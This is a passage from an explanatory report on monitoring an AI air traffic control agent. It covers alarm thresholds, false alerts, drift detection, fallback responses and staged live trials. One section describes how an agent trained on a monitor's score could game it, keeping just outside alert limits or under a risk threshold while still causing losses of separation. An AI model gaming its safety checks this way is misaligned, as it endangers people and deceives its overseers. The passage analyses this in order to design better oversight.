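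The test of cleared levels does protect them, because it doesn't use climb rates. It would flag A's direct climb through B's level regardless of the temperature or what the agent had predicted.

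## Setting alarms and deciding what happens when one sounds

Flagging A's direct climb improves safety only if someone has already decided how much risk is too much, who or what receives the warning, and what happens next. For example, the software could withhold any proposed clearance with more than a 5% risk of losing separation and require the agent to propose another. A's direct climb has an 8% risk, so the software would withhold it. If the software only displayed that risk in the corner of a busy controller's screen, the warning might have no effect.

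### Missed alerts, false alerts and warning time

A missed alert is a hazard that triggers no alarm, and a false alert is an alarm without a hazard. A nuisance alert is correct by the software's own rules but not useful, for example because the controller has already dealt with the conflict. Some studies count nuisance alerts as false and others don't, so their false-alert rates are hard to compare.

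Detection delay is the time from the start of the hazard to the alarm. Warning time is the time from the alarm to the loss of separation. In the slow climb, A loses separation 308 seconds after its clearance. If an alarm sounds after 90 seconds, the detection delay is 90 seconds and the warning time is 218 seconds. The radio call, the pilot's response and the descent took 79 seconds in the earlier calculation, which leaves the controller more than two minutes to notice and decide.

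Raising the alarm threshold reduces missed conflicts but increases false alerts. Suppose predictions of the passing distance have a standard deviation of 1.41 miles, as before. An alarm set at 5 miles misses 24% of the pairs that will really pass 4 miles apart and sounds for 2% of those that will pass 8 miles apart. An alarm set at 7 miles misses only 2% of the first group but sounds for 24% of the second. Far more pairs pass at 8 miles than at 4, so the second setting produces many more false alerts. Waiting until the aircraft are closer improves the prediction and reduces both errors, but leaves less warning time.

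### One real alert in a hundred

Even a very good alarm is usually wrong if the hazard is rare. Suppose a real hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours, the alarm detects 99% of hazards, and it gives one false alert every 100 hours. In 10,000 hours it sounds for 0.99 real hazards on average and gives 100 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) = 0.0098

or about 1 in 100. In a sector open for 16 hours a day, the alarm would sound roughly once a week, and a real hazard would occur about every 20 months. Better detection hardly helps, because even a perfect detector would leave the 100 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to about one in 10,000 hours.

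Whether 1 real alert in 100 is acceptable depends on the response. If a controller looks at two aircraft for ten seconds after each alert, 100 false alerts take up 17 minutes in 10,000 hours, which is little time to spend on catching a real conflict. Taking the agent out of service 100 times for one real hazard would be much harder to justify. A sensitive alarm can therefore be used to prompt a brief look, but a more disruptive response needs a second check. If that check confirmed 99% of the real hazards and only 5% of the false alerts, about one confirmed alert in six would be real.

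Error rates for conflict alerts in service vary widely. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en route centres and 44% of those around airports were unnecessary, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts and classed 47% of the alerts as false.

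The worst published case of false alarms is from upper airspace in West Africa. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of 2023. Only two were genuine. Of the rest, 229 involved a single aircraft that the software had tracked twice because it failed to match the radar position with the aircraft's own broadcast, and 29 involved no aircraft at all. Fixing the duplicate tracks would remove 258 alerts, but 55 of the remaining 57 would still be false.

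The evidence is mixed on whether controllers start to ignore an alarm like this. Wickens and colleagues found no such "cry wolf" effect. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded. But 7 of the 26 controllers whom Diack and colleagues surveyed said they suppressed the alerts, and IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic organisations to switch off safety systems completely.

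The American result may not apply to someone supervising an agent. Those controllers were directing the traffic themselves, so they often knew about a conflict before the software detected it. A supervisor with little to do may depend on the alarm. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists among the hazards of future systems that a controller relies too much on the automation and fails to notice a deviation when no alert sounds.

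### Detecting a slow decline

An agent can also get worse gradually, for instance as airlines change how they fly. A limit on each day's result won't catch this if every day is only slightly bad. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

Here x is the latest measurement and k is an allowance a little above the normal value. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. Good results bring S down, but never below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline.

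In the earlier check on climb predictions, about 5 climbs in 100 should fall outside the predictor's 95% range. The scorer counts those that do in each batch of 100 climbs, to detect a rise to 8 per batch. A reasonable k is 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8, and h is set at 8.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs outside the range | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
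| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | **9.0** |

The alarm sounds at the ninth batch. No single batch is unusual, since a healthy predictor would give 9 or more in about 6% of batches. With these settings, a predictor whose rate stayed at 5 would cause a false alarm only once in a few hundred batches. If the rate rose to 8, the test would take about six batches on average to detect it.

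At 100 climbs a day, that is a detection delay of about six days. This is fine for drift, because each day adds only a little risk and engineers need several days of data to see a pattern. It is useless for A and B, because they have about five minutes and their dangerous climb would add at most one to a batch. A CUSUM alarm should also have a different recipient, the engineers responsible for the agent, who can investigate and, if necessary, withdraw the agent before its next session.

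A hot summer could also set off the test by changing how fast aircraft climb, even if the software had not changed. That alarm would still be useful, because every risk figure based on the old climb rates would be wrong until someone corrected those rates.

### Short-term conflict alert

Short-term conflict alert uses each aircraft's tracked position, height, speed and rate of climb to project its path a short way ahead, and alerts the controller if two paths come too close. It does not suggest a solution. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, says such systems give up to two minutes' warning.

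The settings vary a lot between countries. Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, a study for EUROCONTROL, grouped the European systems by their approach. These are three of the groups for en route airspace:

| Main aim | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Look-ahead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 2.5 miles | 500 ft | 55 seconds |
| Prevent collisions and serious losses of separation | 4.9 miles | 750 ft | 70 seconds |
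| Prevent any loss of separation | 5 miles | 800 ft | 120 seconds |

Around airports, look-ahead times start at 40 seconds. Even the most cautious vertical limit is below the required 1,000 feet, which reduces nuisance alerts from properly separated aircraft.

Aveneau and colleagues also proposed that the most cautious systems should alert for at least 95% of conflicts that would otherwise leave less than half the required separation, but only 50% of those that would breach it slightly. The limit they tested for these systems allowed up to 80% of alerts to concern aircraft that would have stayed separated anyway. They proposed that fewer than 20% of alerts should come less than 20 seconds before separation is lost.

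In an analysis of 180 incidents, mostly from France, Switzerland and Germany, en-route alerts came on average 26 seconds before the aircraft lost separation. Controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert, and pilots began to manoeuvre about 10 seconds after that. This would leave 6 seconds, in which an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute descends only 150 feet. In an average case, then, the controller could make the loss of separation less severe but not prevent it. Controllers did not react to about 14% of alerts.

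Ordinary alerts probably turn out better than this sample suggests, because it favoured serious incidents. The 26-second figure also covers only cases in which separation was eventually lost, so it leaves out alerts that controllers acted on in time. The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that adding information from the aircraft, including the level the crew has selected, reduced nuisance alerts without reducing relevant ones and gave earlier warnings. This information can also reveal an unsafe clearance before the aircraft starts to follow it.

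### Collision avoidance in the cockpit

Cockpit collision avoidance leaves less time, but the person receiving the alarm has less to do. The equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and doesn't depend on ground radar. Above flight level 200, it warns the pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it tells them to climb or descend, and it coordinates with the other aircraft so that the two receive opposite instructions.

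The designers allow pilots five seconds to respond to an instruction from the cockpit system. Aveneau and colleagues found that pilots who responded took about five seconds on average, but that in incidents where only the cockpit system gave an alert, pilots did not react to 19% of its instructions. A civilian aircraft received an instruction only about once every 1,365 flight hours, excluding deliberate encounters such as military interceptions.

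Newer versions should make fewer errors of both kinds. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* reports simulations in which ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% and gave fewer unnecessary alerts.

### When the alert was missing at Überlingen

The 2002 collision between a Tupolev and a DHL cargo aircraft shows what can happen when an alarm is partly out of service. The aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich, and all 71 people on board both aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the events.

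Technicians were working on the Zurich system that night and had switched the controllers' displays to a backup mode, which removed the visual conflict alert. The controller on duty knew that the backup mode required 7 miles of separation instead of 5, but nobody had explained that the visual alert was gone. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off for much of this time. The second controller had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years.

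| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes 30 seconds | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich |
| 2 minutes 8 seconds | The conflict alert sounds at Karlsruhe, a neighbouring centre. Controllers there try eleven times to telephone Zurich |
| About 40 seconds | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | The cockpit system tells the cargo aircraft to descend. The Tupolev's system tells its crew to climb, but they keep descending as the controller instructed |
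| 32 seconds | A separate audible alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody hears it |
| 13 seconds | The cargo crew report their descent, and the controller does not hear them |

BFU concluded that the missing visual alert would have given the controller ample time to keep the aircraft apart. BFU also blamed staffing and contradictory international rules on whether pilots should follow the controller or the cockpit system.

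The Karlsruhe alert worked as designed, but it reached people who could not act on it. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first. The Zurich telephone system came back on 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody answered the calls that followed. The Zurich controller probably ignored the ringing because nobody had reported the system as working again.

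A monitor for an agent needs an alarm that sounds when the monitor itself fails, and an agreed response, such as giving the sector a second controller or stopping the agent. Anyone who switches off part of the monitor for maintenance should have to confirm that this response is in place.

### Choosing a response

The same alarm can lead to several responses, which need very different amounts of time.

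| Response | Time needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the controller | About 20 seconds before the aircraft begins to manoeuvre | The controller misses the alert, disbelieves it or has too little time |
| Block a clearance | Less than one radar update, before the agent issues it | The aircraft stays on an earlier clearance that is also unsafe |
| Hand back control | Probably minutes | The controller does not know the traffic |
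| Hold aircraft on safe clearances | None, if separation is already ensured | New aircraft arrive, or one soon has to turn or descend |

The 20-second figure for a warning comes from controllers who were already running the sector. A supervisor who has been watching an agent may need longer, since even the tower controllers in the study Homendy cites could take minutes to notice an abnormal event.

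Blocking a clearance avoids that delay, and alarms about clearances are more often correct because unsafe clearances are much more common than collisions. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 clearances are unsafe, a monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block about 9 or 10 unsafe clearances and 20 safe ones. About one block in three is correct, and a wrong block usually causes only a short delay while the agent finds an alternative.

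Blocking a risky clearance may be more dangerous than allowing it. For example, if aircraft A is climbing slowly towards aircraft B's level, a clearance to descend might take A away from B but bring it fairly close to a third aircraft. A monitor that assessed only the new clearance could block it and leave A heading for B. The monitor should compare the risk with and without the clearance, and alert the controller if both are too high.

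Handing control back to a human controller takes longest. A controller who spent five seconds on the position, level and clearance of each of 15 aircraft would need 75 seconds, and an airliner at 480 knots flies 10 nautical miles in that time. Only then could the controller start working out which aircraft were in conflict. The agent is also most likely to hand back control when the traffic is unusual, which is when the controller would find the traffic hardest to understand.

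The Überlingen controller lost the traffic picture without any handover. The controller was guiding a delayed airliner to a small airport, which meant moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar scales, and then spent longer than intended trying to reach the airport by telephone. After telling the Tupolev to descend, the controller believed the conflict was solved and went back to the other screen. BFU adds that on a typical quiet night, controllers were at greater risk of losing the picture from having too little to do than from having too much. Supervising an agent that rarely needs help could create the same problem.

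Holding aircraft on safe clearances can provide time for a handover. The agent stops issuing clearances, and every aircraft continues on its last one. Aircraft A would be safe with a clearance to 29,000 feet, but not necessarily with one to 34,000 feet. This method therefore works only if the agent has ensured separation all along. In its January 2025 assessment, Hawk failed to ensure separation six times in 90 minutes of traffic, and stopping it at those moments might not have been safe.

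Holding also works only for a limited time. If a new aircraft enters every two minutes, seven or eight arrive in a quarter of an hour, so neighbouring sectors have to stop sending traffic or deliver it at safe levels. Arranging this requires a working telephone or data link. Aircraft due to descend to an airport can't wait indefinitely either. A sensible fallback would first hold the aircraft, then tell the neighbouring controllers, and then hand over to a controller already at the desk.

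An agent also needs a rule for aircraft that are following instructions from their cockpit collision avoidance system. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, international rules bar controllers from trying to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over, and an agent should follow the same rule. But the agent may not learn of the instruction. When both aircraft received instructions, only 79% of pilots in Aveneau and colleagues' sample reported them, and the true share is probably lower because the sample came largely from reported incidents. Aircraft could also send the information automatically, but 96% of the messages in that study were empty. If the ground alert has sounded and an aircraft suddenly leaves its cleared level, the agent should assume that the crew may be following a cockpit instruction.

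### Controllers watching Hawk and Falcon

A controller can take over faster, and judge a warning better, if the agent's intentions are easy to see. Procter and colleagues had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and say aloud what they thought. When the controllers selected an aircraft, the display highlighted any others that the agent treated as relevant because they could lose separation with it. A scrolling list showed recent clearances. The display also drew Falcon's planned paths, but Hawk had none to show.

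The highlighting helped most. In one case Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate the gap shrinks by one mile every five minutes. They could tell that Hawk was being overcautious and why, which a supervisor needs to know before overruling an agent.

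The controllers could not tell from the display why Hawk kept one aircraft on assigned headings when they thought it should have gone back to its own navigation. They generally found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, although Falcon showed much more. One controller said Falcon also displayed its plans for all the other flights, and called it "a lot to interpret". This is a difficulty for handovers, because the controller would have to read those plans quickly and in busy traffic.

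Controllers' trust depended on the agent's record as well as the display. They became more negative about an agent each time it failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This reaction is reasonable when the plans are poor, but a supervisor who has lost faith in an agent may also reject its good clearances.

The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part. The controllers watched and commented but did not take over, so the study does not show whether the highlighting would shorten a handover or help someone catch a dangerous clearance. A follow-up could stop the agent without warning and measure how long controllers take to find a planted conflict, with and without the highlighting.

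### Training an agent on the monitor's score

Even a live score that works well may be a poor reward for training the agent, because the agent learns whatever raises the score, which may not be the same as controlling traffic safely.

Suppose developers penalise an agent for every short-term conflict alert, with the alert set to prevent collisions. It sounds only if two aircraft are due to come within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of each other. The agent could avoid every penalty by letting aircraft pass 3 miles apart at the same level, even though each of those encounters is a loss of separation. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training favours clearances that receive fewer penalties.

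A limit on risk can fail in the same way. If a monitor blocks any clearance with more than a 5% risk of a loss of separation, an agent rewarded for efficiency may learn to issue clearances at 4.9%. The limit might have been sensible when few clearances came near it, but 100 clearances a day at 4.9% would lead to about five losses of separation a day unless someone intervened.

Training the agent on one safety measure and monitoring it with another is better than leaving safety measures out of training, because the agent would then have to learn safe control from something else. For example, the reward could use the digital twin's predicted risk, while the live monitor used the test of cleared levels and a separate climb model. If the training score kept improving and the other measures did not, the agent would probably be learning only to raise that score.

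Developers can easily lose this separation when they choose between versions of an agent. If they try 20 versions and keep the one with the fewest live alarms, they are selecting for agents that avoid setting off alarms, even if no version trained on the alarms. They therefore need some measures that they don't use for training or for choosing between versions, such as fresh grades from instructors. A cumulative-sum test on the trained measure would not reveal the problem, because that measure would be improving.

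## Moving from simulation to live traffic in stages

Alarms and a tested fallback make it safer to try an agent on real traffic, but they do not show that the agent is ready. A staged trial gives the agent a little more influence over real aircraft at each step, and continues only if the results meet a standard the team set beforehand. The six stages below are ordered by how much harm a mistake could do. No regulator prescribes exactly these stages.

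| Stage | New evidence | What it cannot show | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the agent handles thousands of varied and deliberately difficult situations | The effect of events and errors missing from the simulator | Clearances that do not ensure separation, in exercises the developers have not seen |
| Recorded real traffic | How it copes with real mixes of aircraft, routes and weather | How pilots and neighbouring controllers would have responded to it | Much worse results than in simulated traffic |
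| Shadow mode | Whether the whole system keeps up with live data | What the agent's clearances would have led to | Late clearances, or unsafe ones that the monitor misses |
| Advice that a controller may reject | How real pilots and aircraft respond to clearances the agent proposed | How the agent would do without a controller filtering its proposals | Controllers accept unsafe advice, or work less safely with the agent than without it |
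| Limited authority | The results of the agent's own decisions, and of real handovers | Performance in heavier traffic or other sectors | A loss of separation to which the agent contributed, or a fallback that fails |
| Wider authority | Many more hours, in more varied conditions | The rate of very rare accidents | One fault affecting several sectors, or a worse record than controllers have |

On the published results, Hawk and Falcon are still at the first stage, because neither has passed Machine Basic Training.

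Before each stage begins, the team should write down which results would stop it, because people who have spent a year preparing a trial can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. The team should also decide how far back the agent should go after each one. A faulty data connection might delay the trial by a week, but if the agent causes a loss of separation, it should return to simulation.

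### Recorded traffic

The scorer can use recorded traffic to restore the situation just before each of the controller's clearances and see what the agent would do. If the agent chooses the same clearance, the recording shows what happened next. Otherwise, the scorer has to simulate the outcome.

The share of the agent's clearances that match the controller's is a poor score. An agent that matches 95 times in 100 probably does so in the easy cases, and the other five may include every difficult conflict of the day. A different clearance also isn't necessarily wrong, since two good controllers would often disagree. It is more useful to collect the mismatches, run the check for ensured separation on both clearances, and give instructors the cases in which only the agent's clearance fails.

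The recordings should include days with storms, radar faults and the busiest hours of the year. Some should be more recent than the simulator's training data, which for the British twin means later than 2019.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and chooses clearances, but nobody sends them to aircraft. A controller runs the sector as usual. The controller should not see the agent's choices, because acting on them would turn the trial into an unapproved advisory service. The connection should also carry data only to the agent, so that a software fault cannot transmit a clearance.

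This trial is the first proper test of the system as a whole, because live traffic keeps moving while the agent computes. The trial can measure how often data arrive late, how long the agent takes in the busiest hour and how many false alerts the monitor gives on an ordinary day. It also tests the path predictions fairly, since software can predict where each aircraft will go under the controller's actual clearances and check those predictions against radar a few minutes later.

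The central weakness of shadow mode is that no aircraft flies the agent's clearances. In the earlier example of aircraft A and B, the controller might clear A to 29,000 ft when the agent would have cleared it straight to 34,000 ft. A levels off below B, and the two pass safely. The log for that hour contains no loss of separation because the controller kept A below B. Nobody can observe whether the agent's clearance would have worked, because A never climbed through B's level at that moment.

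Radar provides part of the answer, because aircraft A climbs the first 2,000 ft under either clearance. That takes 100 seconds at 1,200 ft per minute, and the scorer can use A's actual climb rate to predict the rest more accurately. Everything after that has to be simulated, so the result is subject to the simulator's errors.

There are two ways to run the comparison, and each leaves something out. In the first, the agent starts afresh from the real traffic at every radar update. It never has to deal with the effects of its own decisions, because the controller keeps sorting out the traffic. Since aircraft A does not respond to the agent, the agent may also propose the same climb ten times in a minute, so the scorer has to count repeated proposals as one.

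Alternatively, a simulator can start from the real traffic and fly the agent's clearances from there. The agent then has to handle the results of its own decisions, but the simulated traffic soon stops resembling the real traffic. If an aircraft is flying at 480 knots and the agent turns it 20 degrees away from its real heading, the simulated aircraft is more than 5 miles from the real one in under two minutes. A trial could reasonably use both methods, starting a new simulated branch every few minutes and ending each one after about 15 minutes.

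The British twin already has the live feed that such a trial needs. It follows the second method, because it simulates every aircraft in the agent's own sectors. A real-time experiment was planned for 2026, but no shadow-trial results for Hawk, Falcon or Mallard appear to have been published, so the evidence for all three still comes from simulated traffic.

Shadow mode is also slow. A 90-day trial in a sector open 16 hours a day yields 1,440 hours. Even if no simulated branch had a loss, the rule of three would only put the loss rate below about one in 480 hours. A fast-time simulator produces as many hours in little more than a day. The reason to run a shadow trial is to find what the simulator lacks, so the team should judge it by the faults it uncovers as well as by its loss-free hours.

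Instructors can also compare the controller and the agent more fairly by reviewing their clearances without knowing which of them issued each one. This would reduce any bias against software, though an instructor may still guess the source from an unusual style.

### Advice that a controller may reject

Once a controller can accept the agent's proposals, real pilots fly some of them. The outcomes are now real, but they depend on both the controller and the agent. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe and the controller rejects eight of them, pilots fly only two. Scoring only the flown clearances would miss the other eight, which pilots would also fly once the agent had authority to act alone.

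The log therefore has to keep every proposal and, for each rejected one, the controller's reason. A short list of reasons is enough: unsafe, inefficient, unfamiliar, or the controller already had another plan. Without these reasons, an agent that proposes odd but safe turns looks the same in the log as one whose turns would put aircraft at risk.

Proposals also go out of date. An airliner at 480 knots flies 2.7 nautical miles while a proposal is on the screen for 20 seconds. The software should repeat its safety check when the controller accepts a proposal, and withdraw the proposal if the check fails.

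The greater danger is that controllers stop checking the system's proposals. The trial can test for this by giving the same controllers regular simulator sessions in which some proposals are deliberately unsafe, which should never be done in live traffic. If they accept more of the unsafe proposals each month, the trial should stop, even if the live record looks good.

The team can test whether advice helps at all by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts and off for the others. The test has to run for a long time, because even a large difference can arise by chance. If clearances failed to ensure separation 40 times in 100 hours without advice and 25 times in 100 hours with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in sixteen.

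### Limited and wider authority

A team can limit an agent's authority by type of clearance, airspace, amount of traffic, weather or time of day. Telling a pilot to switch to the next sector's frequency is a reasonable first task, because a mistake is usually easy to correct. After that, the agent could issue any clearance that passes the test of cleared levels and refer the rest to a controller. For example, it could clear A to 29,000 ft by itself, but a controller would have to approve 34,000 ft. This rule is cautious, so the agent would refer many safe climbs, but supervisors could easily understand it.

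EUROCONTROL's plan for ARGOS mentions night traffic as a case in which the software could act alone. Quiet nights are safer for a first trial but provide less evidence. Five aircraft form 10 pairs that could conflict, while fifteen form 105, so a thousand quiet hours contain about as many possible conflicts as 95 busy ones. The limit on how much traffic the agent handles alone should also apply to traffic expected in the next 15 minutes. Otherwise, the agent could reach its limit with a full sector and no controller ready to take over.

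Supervisors can practise taking over at scheduled times when every aircraft already has a clearance that ensures separation. The trial should record how long each supervisor takes to describe the traffic correctly and issue a sound first clearance. If that takes longer than the existing clearances keep aircraft apart, the agent has too much authority, because a supervisor could not take over in time.

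When several sectors run the same agent, they can all lose it at once, a risk that no single-sector trial can reveal. Britain's main and backup flight-plan systems failed together in 2023. If ten sectors with fifteen aircraft each lost the agent, controllers would have to take control of 150 aircraft. A centre that had already cut its staff to one controller for every three sectors could not do this safely. Staffing should therefore fall much more slowly than the agent's authority grows, if it falls at all.

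Even at this stage, operators cannot confirm an accident rate directly from live hours. Ten sectors open 16 hours a day accumulate 58,400 hours a year, so gathering the 19.4 million hours calculated earlier for the European target would take more than 300 years. Operators have to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as clearances that did not ensure separation.

### SMART in the United States

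SMART, the most prominent AI tool now entering American air traffic management, plans traffic flows but does not separate aircraft. The FAA's undated fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The same fact sheet says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". The FAA seems to mean clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many flights due in the same airspace at once, rather than two aircraft on course to meet. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the contract, quotes the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, on "thousands of scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays. The announcement's stated aims are fewer delays, better traffic flow and more capacity.

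SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic and controller staffing. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) explains that specialists in Washington review the results and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to the relevant facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. SMART therefore resembles the advice stage, but it advises on flights hours or days ahead.

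The tool spread quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | An FAA adviser promises a "bounded introduction" at 24,000 ft and above, with key functions still to define |
| 22 June | The FAA announces the contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence |
| 21 September | Limited use begins for traffic at three Washington-area airports |
| 9 October | 25 members of Congress ask the FAA to pause it |
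| 10 November | The FAA announces its extension to all 22 en route centres |

The June remarks come from CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). In September, Kavi and Demirjian reported in The New York Times that the FAA expected nationwide deployment by 2028 (*F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*, 2026). That week, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI (Ryan, *Duffy*, 2026). The nationwide extension came eight weeks later.

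#### Testing and results

The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation but announced the extension on day 50. By then, according to FAA figures reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), SMART had helped find new routes for 180 flights, or between three and four a day. The new routes saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, and about 30 hours in total.

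These efficiency figures are encouraging, but they have the same limitation as a shadow trial. A rerouted flight never flies its original route, so someone had to estimate how long that route would have taken. The averages also leave out other flights, which may have gained or lost time because of the rerouting. Switching SMART's advice on and off for randomly chosen periods, and measuring every flight in the area, would give a much better estimate of its effect.

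The results are weak evidence about safety, because even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as one in 60. For a planning tool, useful safety measures would include how often a sector received more aircraft than SMART predicted, how often controllers had to undo a reroute, and whether losses of separation rose in the sectors that received the extra flights.

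The lawmakers asked about many of these gaps. According to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, they had seen no safety evaluation or test report. Their letter asks:

- whether the FAA made a formal decision to put SMART into service and signed a safety risk document
- whether it skipped or shortened any safety steps to meet the launch date
- how it checked the accuracy of the models, and how they perform in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage
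- whether controllers can override a recommendation that their managers have accepted, and how the FAA records and evaluates such decisions.

The lawmakers also asked what standards SMART had to meet before wider use and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). In October the FAA said it was still testing SMART, training staff and assessing the programme. Its November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

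The controllers' union said the FAA had not consulted it on the tool's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). Days before the launch, airlines could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Politico reporting relayed in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026). But in June, the head of the airlines' trade association had praised the programme and said that airlines were working closely with the FAA.

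Officials can reasonably argue for moving faster with SMART than with an agent that issues clearances. SMART's advice passes through specialists, the command center and local managers, and controllers still separate the aircraft, so a bad recommendation is more likely to cause delay or an overloaded sector than a collision. According to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with Bedford had eased some worries. He still signed the letter a week later.

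But several layers of review protect only if the reviewers sometimes reject recommendations. The share of recommendations that managers decline, and their reasons, would show whether this happens. SMART's early record is also no evidence that an agent could separate aircraft, because SMART has not been used for that.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators already have binding rules for changes to air traffic systems, but most of their material on machine learning is still proposed or advisory.

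| Document | Status | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic service providers, in EU and UK versions | Binding | The provider notifies the authority of a change, assesses its safety and sets criteria for monitoring it in service |
| EU Regulation 2023/1768 on air traffic equipment | Binding in the EU | Equipment that enables controllers to separate aircraft needs a certificate from EASA |
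| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding, but mostly indirect for aviation | New aviation rules on safety-related AI must take account of its requirements, including automatic logging and human oversight |
| EASA's notice of proposed amendment 2025-07 on AI trustworthiness | Proposed in November 2025 | Detailed specifications for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them |
| EASA's concept paper on machine learning, second issue (2024) | Guidance | Developers decide what to record in service and use the data to keep assessing safety |
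| UK Civil Aviation Authority's AI strategy (2024) | Guidance | General principles such as robustness, transparency and accountability |
| FAA's air traffic safety management manual (July 2026) | Binding within the FAA's air traffic organisation | Staff assess and treat the risks of a change, then monitor them |
| FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) | Guidance, mainly for aircraft | Separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use |

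None of these sets a pass mark for an agent's score. Detailed standards for machine learning in air traffic management still seem to be missing, as Pepper and colleagues observed. EASA's 2024 paper and its 2025 proposal concentrate on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which software learns from existing data. They do not fit a reinforcement learning agent well, or a rules-based agent like Hawk, which does not learn.

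The rules on changes matter most for an agent that developers keep improving. Under Regulation 2017/373, the authority decides whether to review a notified change, and if it chooses to, the provider must wait for approval. Retraining an agent or rewriting its rules changes the equipment, so a provider could not treat it as routine maintenance. The provider and the authority could save time by agreeing in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A new display colour might need a short check, while new conflict rules would need the full set of simulations and another period in shadow mode.

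American practice is more complicated because the FAA both regulates and provides air traffic control. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026) stresses continuous safety improvement and cooperation between the agency's branches. Outsiders can judge whether the agency followed its own process for SMART only if it publishes the resulting documents, which is much of what the lawmakers requested.

Recording rules are also inadequate for monitoring an agent. European providers must keep surveillance and radio recordings for at least 30 days, which is long enough to investigate a known incident. But a slow decline in an agent's performance may take months to notice, and the early recordings could be gone by then. The rules predate agents, so providers would also have to choose to keep rejected proposals and the agent's internal plans.

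### Turning live events into tests

An event in live traffic is useful for testing only if somebody can reproduce it. For example, an agent clears an aircraft through another's level, the climb is unexpectedly slow, and a controller intervenes in time. The team could proceed like this:

1. The duty supervisor saves the full log, from at least 15 minutes before the event, with the versions of all software and settings.
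2. An engineer replays the recorded clearances in the simulator. If the simulated aircraft climbs faster than the real one did, the simulator has a fault, and earlier scores that relied on it need another look.
3. The test manager writes down what an acceptable agent should have done, with help from an instructor who was not on duty.
4. The test manager creates variants with other aircraft types, crossing angles, winds and pilot delays.
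5. The developers receive about half of the variants. The rest stay hidden.
6. The corrected agent takes the hidden variants and the whole older test set, since curing one fault can cause another.
7. The agent returns to the trial at a stage that depends on the size of the correction.

If the developers received every variant, they could fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The hidden variants become less useful once developers have read detailed results from them, so the test manager has to keep adding new ones.

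These tests should stay separate from the runs used to estimate a failure rate, because they over-represent trouble.

The team learns of an event only if a person or a system notices it. Many of the dangerous encounters near Washington before the 2025 collision involved no rule violation. Instructors should therefore also review a random sample of hours with no reported events.

### A checklist for a live trial

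The thresholds below are examples for a team to adjust before a trial starts, not official limits. One named executive, who is not responsible for delivering the agent on time, should decide whether to move to the next stage. The duty supervisor must be able to stop the agent at any moment without asking permission.

| Records to keep | Measure | Example threshold and response | Responsible person | Review |
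|---|---|---|---|---|
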